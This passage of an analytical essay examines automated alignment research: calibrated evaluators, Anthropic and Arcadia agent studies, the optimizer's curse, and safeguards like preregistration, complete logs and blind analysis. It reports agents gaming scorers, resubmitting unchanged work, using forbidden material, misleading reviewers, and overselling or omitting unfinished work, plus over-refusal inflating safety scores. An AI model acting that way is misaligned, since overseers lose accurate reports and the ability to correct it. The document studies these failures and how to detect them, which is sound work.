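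| Arrangement | Accuracy | Calibration error, similar questions | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, with a prompt to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary training, with a separate evaluator | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| One model trained for accuracy and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Changing the prompt requires the fewest resources but achieved little by itself. The single model did slightly better than the separate evaluator, perhaps because it could use what it had worked out while answering. In mathematics, however, their calibration error was the same, and the separate evaluator was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a discrimination of 0.78, against 0.67 for the single model). Preliminary training on 500 examples raised the single model's discrimination to 0.78 but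 cut its accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%.

None of these models had a reward for boldness, so the results provide little evidence about how well shared weights would work with one. Training the proposer cannot change a separate evaluator, but the evaluator can still become outdated as the proposer starts to produce kinds of ideas the evaluator has never seen. Dash and colleagues make the related point that judges need to be calibrated on what the current model produces, not only on an old test set. The developer would need to keep testing the evaluator on the proposer's latest ideas and retrain it on their measured results.

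The evaluator should also report a probability instead of a verdict. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a verifier gains 1 point for a correct verdict, loses 0.8 for approving a wrong answer and loses 0.3 for rejecting a right one. Its expected score is highest if it approves only answers that are at least 58% likely to be right. That makes it suitably strict, but an approval doesn't show whether that likelihood is 60% or 99%. With a stated probability, the developer can require a 5% chance of being right before a cheap experiment and a much higher chance before a release.

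A developer could train a proposer and an evaluator without doubling the cost by keeping one underlying model and training a small set of added weights for each role. Barakat and colleagues changed only about 2.6 million added weights to train their model of 1.5 billion. Both roles would still start from the same knowledge and blind spots, so the evaluator could be well calibrated on average and still miss the mistakes that the proposer is most likely to make.

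## Records of automated alignment research runs

A developer can train and test a proposer and an evaluator separately, but a research agent has to do both jobs for days at a time. In Anthropic's two 2026 studies of automated alignment researchers, teams of agents did both with little human help. The records show how widely the agents searched and how well their best methods did on tests the agents had not been trying to pass.

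### Nine agents on one problem

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents had to train the student well using only the teacher's unreliable labels.

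Their score was the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

where the best accuracy is what the student reaches after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. In the example, those scores would mean accuracies of about 65% and 79%.

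The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They worked for a combined 800 hours and could invent methods, while the two researchers only adapted existing ones. They could also submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 therefore probably overestimates performance on new data. Some agents also raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the data or the scoring, in ways that none of the authors had predicted. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries.

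### Vague directions and detailed plans

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine received no directions, and its agents soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The undirected team still scored almost three times as much as the human researchers, according to Anthropic, so it must have reached a little under 0.69. The directed team improved faster, finished higher and kept working on a wider range of methods. There was only one team of each kind, so some of that difference could be luck.

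Detailed plans worked less well than vague directions. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and agents using this pool made much slower progress. Many of the ideas were versions of self-training, and many that sounded well founded didn't work. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Without one, they tested an idea's main assumption with a small experiment before starting a full training run. These findings come from informal trials, not a controlled comparison.

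Wen and colleagues also explain how an agent can persist with an idea after a bad result. If an idea scores badly because its training run became unstable, a search program that keeps or drops ideas by score alone might abandon the whole direction. A language model can find the fault in the training logs, correct the settings and rerun the experiment. It then has a good reason to continue even if it still thinks the idea will probably fail, so at least this kind of persistence doesn't require overconfidence.

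### Unexpected successes and a failed transfer

The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One successful method, which the researchers call "alien", kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representations, and it recovered 75% of the gap. The researchers suggest that variety may matter more than research taste in a search.

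Testing ideas that experts doubted was clearly worthwhile here because each test took few resources. But the authors published no forecasts and don't report how many of the directions they doubted failed. If they had given each of ten directions a 20% chance and two had worked, they would have been well calibrated despite being surprised twice.

Methods that scored well on the original task did not always work on others. Anthropic applied the two best methods to new tasks, allowing changes to their settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding, where the untrained predictions it relied on were much weaker.

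The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the technical account it had recovered 78% of the gap, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, so another attempt might succeed. This single failed transfer shows that recovering 78% of the gap on a small model was a poor guide to the gain on a large one, but not that the agents' methods are useless in production.

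### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, Chen and colleagues set teams of five agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each team had up to 48 hours. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and a method was scored on each by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The evaluator combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would score 19%, although its ordinary average is 54%.

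The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues report that the best ones closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). In the main run, the best method for deception closed 82%.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea but could not run experiments or revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model's general abilities had not dropped too far.

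Anthropic gives deception as an example of the result, with the agents closing 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all the human proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, so the best human proposal closed somewhere between 62% and 71% of the gap, which is much closer to the agents' result than the headline comparison suggests.

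Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between the agents and the human researchers. They warn that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards, and the researchers contributed only about four ideas per failure. With that many attempts, the agents would probably have had the highest score even if their typical idea were no better than a human one. Being able to make so many attempts is still a practical advantage, because the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

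The best human and agent methods for deception shared a main idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The human proposal was more cautious and described one of its choices as "a budget heuristic, not a guarantee of larger gains". The agent's proposal stated that its training examples would force the model to respond to whether a statement was true. The agent's method did better, but this doesn't show that confidence helped, because the evaluator scored the trained model and not the proposal's wording, and the agents' search had many more attempts.

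### How the August study protected its scores

The system froze each agent's description of its method before training, so the agent could not change its explanation to suit the result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data or help from larger models, and another checked that the code matched the description. The evaluator scored only work that the monitors had approved.

Agents submitted a trained model to the separate evaluator and received scores, but never saw the test questions. The held-out test was stored under a different user account, where the agents' account could not read it. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this test.

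For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the method with the best held-out score from several leading ones. Because they had used the held-out test to choose, they needed another test to check the result. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the target model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Neither the agents nor the researchers had used Petri to choose a method in the main experiment. The chosen methods made the models safer than their untrained versions on almost every failure and conversation length.

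For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard, and the results also suggest how far to trust its rankings.

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Prompt injection means following instructions that someone has hidden in the data a model is processing. The leaderboard separated poor methods from decent ones on both prompt injection and deception. But on deception, the top-scoring method was no safer than a middling one, and a method with a small positive score was worse than no training. A developer could use such a leaderboard to discard weak methods, but should audit several of the rest before choosing one. Too few methods were audited to tell whether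 safety gains stop at high scores or only get smaller.

Using several benchmarks also mattered. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. For the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the result 12% worse on a third. Three teams each used a single benchmark to try to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Their methods scored well on their own benchmark but brought almost no average improvement on the others.

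A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 points out of 100, but the evaluator rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. Without the check on refusals, the run would have more than doubled its score by making the model less useful.

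After the main runs, another monitor checked the agents' records for rule-breaking and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted unchanged work to try to get a higher score by chance. In the others, it had tried to use forbidden material or mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged entries became a reported method. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor could have missed some violations and ran on the same kind of model as the agents.

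The frozen descriptions do not include the agent's estimate of the probability that the method will work. Asking for one would have taken almost no effort and would have produced about 1,600 forecasts with known results. Researchers could then have checked whether the agents' boldest proposals were also their most overconfident, and whether agents gave up sooner on ideas they doubted.

### Two titles for one study

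Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the August study under two titles. One is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The other says that automated researchers can mitigate "well-characterized" alignment failures. The version with the narrower title is a little more cautious throughout. It says that the methods "largely" preserved the models' abilities, and it refers to benchmarks chosen in advance, while the other version refers to an objective benchmark.

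Both versions report the same main results and conclude only that automating research on well-characterized failures may soon be practical. The narrower title matches that conclusion and does not reflect a change in the evidence. It is unclear which version came first, so there is no basis for calling the narrower title a correction.

The word "largely" is justified. Chen and colleagues found that the models became worse at following instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop alone was small enough to be chance, and the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if nothing had really changed and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. Some runs used the same starting model, so they are not fully independent, but a real loss is still likely. Anthropic's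 claim in its summary that the agents improved safety "without degrading capabilities" is too strong.

### Why variety helped in only one study

In April, different starting directions seemed to help a lot. In August, the variety of ideas stayed about the same or fell slightly while scores kept rising, and most teams settled on one kind of method. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the research literature. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents' progress did not correlate with how broadly they explored.

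That finding is weaker than it sounds because the best score so far can never fall, and it will rise over a run whether or not variety is useful. Teams also made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of the run, before several of them had narrowed their search. This could mean that early variety helped, or just that the first improvements were the easiest to find.

Chen and colleagues ran a better test by deliberately varying the starting ideas. They compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 that did not, and the two groups did about equally well. They then compared three kinds of five-agent team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each: teams with no human idea, teams whose agents all shared one, and teams whose agents each had a different one. Neither kind of guidance helped, and the unguided teams had the highest final average.

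But the variety in these teams didn't last. At first, the proposals from teams with five ideas were about as varied as an even spread over 3.7 kinds of method, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared an idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run the figure was 1.3 for all three kinds of team. In April, the directed team stayed varied for much longer. The August experiment shows that five different starting ideas are not enough to keep a team's search varied, but it provides little evidence about teams that do stay varied.

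The instructions also differed. The April agents had vague directions and could decide what to do with them, while the August agents had to carry out a complete human proposal faithfully before changing or dropping it. Detailed plans had already worked badly in the April trials, so the August result may partly reflect how specific the ideas were.

Differences between the problems may matter even more. The August teams worked on well-studied failures and began by surveying methods that had already worked for other researchers. If the literature points to a good approach, agents lose little by converging on it. The known solutions to the April problem were less satisfactory, so agents could lose more by settling early on self-training.

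One of the August side experiments supports this explanation, since more attempts did not make up for searching among the wrong kind of method. Chen and colleagues restricted a sycophancy team to standard training on example answers, though the team could create any examples it liked. It tried more methods than any other team in the comparison, but its best closed only 4.5% of the gap, against 26.4% for an unrestricted team. Allowing one additional training technique raised the result to 18.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

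Sharing results may help a team abandon a poor method sooner. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read one another's findings, the best score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. However, repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than this drop, so the forum's effect remains uncertain. Simulated scientists with scarce data sometimes did better when they shared less, but the agents in this study did not.

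Requiring novelty had mixed effects. In two further runs, agents could test a method only if an AI judge rated it above 60 out of 100 for how surprising it was. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above those of the best human ideas. The novel method for power seeking did as well as the ordinary one on the benchmarks and was much safer in the Petri audit. The novel method for sycophancy scored higher than the ordinary one on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

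These results show that a bold search can find both a better method and one that only looks better, and that benchmark scores did not distinguish between the two. With one run per failure, the results can't show how often novelty helps. A developer who wants to know whether lasting variety helps could assign each agent a kind of method for the whole run, repeat this with several teams, and compare their results on a fresh audit.

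### Using the audit as a target

The August study had more success with a large production model than the April one. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agents tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

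The agents searched directly on the large model this time, so they did not have to transfer a method from a small one. But they also guided the search by trying to improve the Petri score, which had been an independent final test in the main experiment. A different audit should therefore confirm the 65% before a developer treats it as an estimate of how safe the model would be in use.

### Mistaken impressions of a run

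Even with a good scoring system, researchers can misunderstand what their agents are doing. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation, ran groups of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours at a time, and each run produced a couple of hundred submissions. The team paused some conversations, copied them, and asked the agent in each copy what it was working on and why. An AI judge then rated how closely the agent's aim matched what the researchers wanted.

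In one run, the agents taught a model to recognise combinations of made-up concepts. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought that every agent had stayed focused and done useful work. The check-ins showed problems that the researcher had missed, although none of them ruined the run. One agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor's, another had started to optimise the held-out score directly, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in the hope of a lucky result.

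In another task, agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, which an AI judge scored. The agents concluded that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting similar versions, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. Requests to do proper research had little lasting effect. The researcher dismissed a repeat of this run as a failure, but the check-ins showed periods of real work. One agent gathered new data after a restart, then went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

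The run that Arcadia considered most successful had a broken measure. The agents were looking for ways to make a hidden behaviour in a model survive further training, and they reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. Agents in a second run behaved in much the same way. The team attributes this to the agents having no score left to gain, which left them free to pursue the purpose of the task. Two runs are too few to establish this, and a developer could not rely on agents to replace every bad test with a better one.

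In a check-in, an agent may lie or misdescribe its aims, and a direct question may prompt it to give the answer the researcher wants. The blog-post task also told agents which conclusion to support, which may have encouraged them to treat the task as a contest. Comparing each answer with what the agent had just submitted would give stronger evidence than the answer alone. The Arcadia team also suspects that researchers who ask an AI to analyse the logs will tell it to look for what they already expect. Using the same list of questions for every run, successful or not, would reduce that risk.

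### Overselling finished work

An agent can follow the rules during a run and still give a misleading account of it afterwards. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes this as a common problem in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped difficult parts, played down problems and claimed to have finished. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published study and test some further questions, it often left out substantial parts without saying so in its report.

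When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. Overselling therefore differs from overconfidence. An overconfident agent overstates the probability that its work is correct when asked, whereas an agent that oversells may answer accurately but leave that estimate out of its report. A calibration test based on direct questions would miss overselling, which developers can reduce by requiring every report to list unfinished work and give a probability for each main claim.

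Asking the agent won't help if it has been misled itself. Greenblatt found that agents sometimes believed inaccurate write-ups by other agents and repeated their claims. Separate AI reviewers helped, but they could also be fooled, occasionally even when they had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. They were also less critical when the agent under review wrote their instructions. The most serious problem for a system with a proposer and an evaluator is that reviewers' ratings could have surprisingly little to do with actual progress, because runs that cheated and exaggerated looked better while achieving less.

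These observations come mostly from one person's use of the models on unusually difficult tasks, with no count of how often each problem occurred. Greenblatt suspected the cause was training on tasks where graders could not easily tell good work from work that looked good. For tasks like the ones in the essay, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and 45% that it would almost disappear. But Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. Judging whether a model is safe to release is often such a task.

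Newer models seem to behave better in some respects. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure covers misaligned behaviour in general, so it doesn't show whether Astra's reports of its own work became more accurate.

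## How exploration can distort a risk estimate, and what prevents it

An agent can report every result accurately and still leave a developer with too high an opinion of its best method. When an agent tries many methods and keeps the one with the highest score, that score tends to be partly luck. If the developer then uses the score to estimate how safe the model is, the luck distorts the risk estimate, even if nobody was overconfident.

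### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis and shows that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

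The same thing happens when some options really are better than others. Suppose an agent tests 150 methods for making a model less deceptive, about as many as a typical team tried in the August study by Chen and colleagues. The methods' true effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. On average, the highest of 150 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 13.2 points above the mean score.

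Part of that lead is real and part is luck. The scores have a variance of 25, of which 16 comes from real differences between methods and 9 from noise. When both follow normal distributions, the expected true value of a method is

average + [σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (score − average),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true effects and τ (tau) is that of the noise. Here the fraction is 16/25, or 0.64. The winner's true value is therefore about 8.5 points above average, and the other 4.8 points are luck.

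The agent was still right to pick the winner, since no other method had a higher expected value. Trying more methods would also help. With 1,500 methods, ten times as many, the winning score would be about 16.8 points above average and its expected true value about 10.7. The true improvement would be a little over two points larger, though the score would also overstate it by a little over one point more.

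Smith and Winkler also found that the expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. Their 2007 correction replaced the figures for this result because of a simulation error, but the pattern held. In the example, doubling the spread of true effects to 8 points would cut the part of the winning score that is due to luck from 4.8 points to 2.8.

### Shrinkage and fresh tests

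The formula pulls each score towards the average, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind, which they call "disciplined skepticism". To use the formula, a developer has to know how much of the variation in scores is noise, and can find out by training with the same method several times. If the scores from those repeated runs have a variance of 9 and the scores of all the methods have a variance of 25, real differences between methods account for the remaining 16.

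Shrinkage can change the ranking when some tests are noisier than others, but not when every test is equally noisy. For example, a method that scores 10 points above average on a test with a noise level of 3 has an expected true value of 6.4, while a method that scores 12 points above average on a test with a noise level of 6 has one of 3.7. The developer should therefore prefer the method with the lower score.

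The formula can underestimate rare breakthroughs. Suppose one method in 100 is a breakthrough worth 20 points more than the average, and the rest vary as before. If a method scores 20 points above average, the formula puts its true value at 12.8 points above average. But an ordinary method is so unlikely to score that high that this one is almost certainly a breakthrough, with an expected value of nearly 20.

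A fresh test of the winner doesn't require assuming a particular distribution. The luck that helped the method win has no effect on the new test, so the new score is right on average. It is still noisy, but the developer can combine it with the result of the first test. In the original example, if the new score is 6 points above average, the best estimate is about 7.5, between the new score and the 8.5 expected beforehand.

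The test stays fresh only if the developer doesn't use it to choose again. Suppose the developer retests ten equally good finalists and reports the highest new score. That score will be about 4.6 points too high on average, almost as much as before. The Petri audit in the August study guarded against this.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Fresh tests correct for lucky results but not for faults in the test itself. A model that has learned to recognise safety tests and behave well in them will pass a new one as easily as the old one. This is one reason Bowkis and colleagues expect automated alignment research to produce overconfident safety assessments, even if none of the agents is scheming.

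Developers cannot safely test a powerful model by putting it in a position to do serious harm. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about the model in real use. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear standard of success and that people make systematic errors in it. Other sciences have the same difficulty but can usually recover from mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until later experiments and theory led physicists to drop the idea. In alignment, a mistaken assessment could lead developers to put a dangerous model into use before anyone corrects the mistake.

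Training could also make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's papers contain 15 obvious errors and five subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 14 errors and miss six. The developer then trains the agent to write papers that reviewers approve of, and the next batch has one obvious error and ten subtle ones. Reviewers now catch about two errors and miss nine. They would probably conclude that the work had improved greatly, although they had missed more errors than before.

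If the number of subtle errors had stayed at five, the training would have helped. So the argument depends on whether rewarding approval creates new errors that reviewers can't see, and there is little direct evidence on this. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can mislead people about their work, but not that training makes the models' errors harder to detect.

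Some errors might be easy to correct but hard to notice because no person would make them. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may also miss such errors because they are rushing to check thousands of pages of AI research.

### Ten papers with a shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Treating the papers as independent would make the agent look much safer than it is.

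Suppose an assessor gives the model a 50% chance of being dangerous before reading the ten papers. Each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, each one triples the odds that the model is safe. After all ten, the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, and the estimated risk is about 0.002%.

Now suppose all ten papers assume that the model cannot recognise the tests. After reading everything, the assessor still sees a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case none of the papers provides any evidence and the risk returns to 50%. The overall risk is then

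0.9 × 0.002% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

or about 3,000 times the first estimate. The table shows how other collections of evidence would change the result, if every assumption has a 10% chance of being false and the assumptions fail independently.

| Evidence | Risk that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.002% |
| Ten papers that share one assumption | 5% |
| 100 papers that share one assumption | 5% |
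| Two sets of five papers, each set with its own assumption | 0.6% |
| Ten papers that share one assumption, and one that doesn't need it | 1.7% |

Adding another 90 papers of the same kind does not reduce the risk, but adding one that doesn't rely on their shared assumption cuts it by about two thirds. The assessor also has a strong reason to examine that assumption, because halving the chance that it is false would halve the risk. Bold agents can therefore help with evaluation too, if they look for evidence that depends on different assumptions. Running 100 versions of the most successful experiment would make the assessment look better supported without making it more reliable.

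Overlap is harder to trace in real evidence. Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources: agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and researchers share methods and concepts. Assessors may not know about some of these links, and others can appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to influence its own training, this would simultaneously undermine every paper that assumed it couldn't. An agent could simplify the calculation by picking out a few key papers, but the result would then depend on its judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from engineering safety cases, where analysts use networks of probabilities to map which pieces of evidence depend on each other.

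### Research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" work, they only have to see whether a score improved. In normal science, they can check whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new, testable predictions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can do little except think about it, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

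Carlsmith regards much of alignment research as normal science, which people have been fairly good at evaluating. AI agents could do a huge amount of it, including experiments on how to check the work of other AI agents. Developers could then use the results to automate conceptual alignment research more safely. In one such experiment, which Bowkis and colleagues also propose, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and another would try to find them with the help of AI. Because the experimenters would know where the errors were, they could measure how many the reviewers missed and whether the reviewers' confidence was justified.

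AI companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem, since they need to check AI work in many other fields. Carlsmith admits that this incentive may not be enough, because mistakes in those fields may be less dangerous and the solutions may come too late. He also doubts that AI assistance could let ordinary online workers judge new research in string theory. If the agents were scheming, they might sabotage their research or withhold their best work, so developers would need stricter checks.

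Bowkis and colleagues doubt that skill at checkable tasks will carry over to the final judgement. An agent trained to predict the results of honesty tests could become very good at it even if the tests do not measure honesty. The August study partly supports both sides. Agents found methods that did well in a separate audit, as Carlsmith would hope, but the method with the highest score for deception was no safer than a middling one. Carlsmith's plan seems a good way to find better methods and checks, but it does less to justify a very low risk estimate, because combining all the evidence remains partly conceptual work.

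### Registering the plan beforehand

Honest researchers can mislead themselves by trying many things and reporting what worked, and scientists in several fields have developed safeguards against this. Psychology journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it agrees to publish the study whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

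Selective reporting probably explains only part of this gap. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. But even among the registered reports that tested new hypotheses, only about half found support for them. A success rate of 96% would be hard to believe even if nearly every hypothesis were true, because many psychology studies are too small to detect real effects reliably.

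Registered reports also make it safer for scientists to test unlikely hypotheses, because a negative result will still be published. A developer could do the same for an agent by judging its experiments on their plan and execution, and accepting negative results as finished work.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two of 25 trials found such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other outcome, which researchers without a registered plan might have presented as the main result.

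None of the earlier trials was registered and all the later ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes, such as better standard treatment, which left less room for a new drug to help. Registration also doesn't make the chosen outcome the right one. An agent could register a safety test and report the result faithfully even though the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

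AI agents can also get around registration more easily than doctors can. A large medical trial takes years, but an agent might run an experiment 20 times in a day and then register a plan for the version that worked. The August study's system recorded each method before training, but developers get the full benefit only if they also prevent or record private runs made before registration.

### Complete logs and blind analysis

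A complete log shows how many attempts were made to get a result. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used something close to one, because drug companies must report their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of 74 antidepressant trials (51%) positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 94% of those appeared positive. Most of the trials that the FDA did not consider positive were unpublished, and journal articles presented 11 others as positive.

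Logs matter at least as much when an agent can resubmit its work. Suppose 20% of an agent's models are safe, and a test passes 95% of the safe models and, by chance, 5% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes its only test has an 83% chance of being safe. If the agent may test a model up to 20 times and reports only that it passed, the report is still true, but the chance that the model is safe falls to 28%, because a dangerous model has a 64% chance of passing at least once. A model whose log shows 19 failures before the pass is almost certainly dangerous.

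This calculation assumes that luck varies from one test to the next. If a model passes because it recognises the test, the log will accurately record 20 passes without revealing the problem. A log also omits ideas that an agent rejected before running anything, and it is useful only if somebody analyses it.

Blind analysis addresses choices that researchers make after collecting the data. They work with altered data, for instance with a hidden number added to every measurement, and see the real result only after they have finalized the analysis. This prevents them from searching for mistakes only when they dislike a result. Suppose a safety method has no effect, but bugs raise its score by 5 points in 20% of analyses and lower it by 5 points in another 20%. An agent that checks only disappointing results will fix the bugs that lower the score and leave the others. Even though every bug it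 fixes is real, it will report an average gain of 1 point.

Support for blind analysis comes mostly from this kind of reasoning and from long use in physics. Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers tested it in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023) by having 120 teams answer the same questions with the same data. Teams that planned their analysis on altered data departed from the plan less often than teams that registered a plan without seeing data. The experiment did not show whether their conclusions were more accurate.

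Blinding does not prevent errors in the measurements themselves. In 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The physicists had analysed their data blind, using outdated timing corrections until the analysis was final, but the main cause of the error was a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Other physicists doubted the result because it contradicted so much earlier evidence, and further checks found the fault. If a safety test wrongly shows that a model is safe, the result may not surprise anyone enough to prompt similar checks.

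### Hiding the proposer's confidence

An evaluator can also avoid counting the same evidence twice by judging a result without seeing how confident the proposer is. Suppose an experiment's result is three times as likely if a method works as if it doesn't, and the proposer and evaluator both start from even odds. The proposer updates correctly and reports a 75% chance that the method works. If the evaluator updates on the experiment and then treats the proposer's 75% as further evidence, it multiplies the odds by 3 twice and reaches 90%.

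Little direct evidence supports this safeguard in AI research. Greenblatt observed that AI reviewers were less critical when the agent under review wrote their instructions, which suggests that proposers can influence evaluators. But this was one person's experience, and it concerned instructions rather than stated probabilities. In question-answering experiments, separately trained evaluators were much better calibrated than ordinary models, but the experiments did not test whether hiding the first model's confidence made a difference.

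Hiding the number could also lose information, because the proposer may have noticed an unstable training run or a strange output that it left out of its report. The evaluator could give its own estimate first, then read the proposer's estimate and reasons, and change its mind only if the reasons include new evidence. The developer could keep both estimates to see how much the proposer tends to influence the evaluator.

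A developer could apply all these safeguards to the ten papers in the earlier example by having agents register each study, analyse it blind, log every attempt and send the result to an evaluator that isn't told how confident they are. But if all ten papers assumed that the model couldn't recognise tests, and that assumption had a 10% chance of being false, the risk would still be 5%.

### An outside review of a real risk assessment

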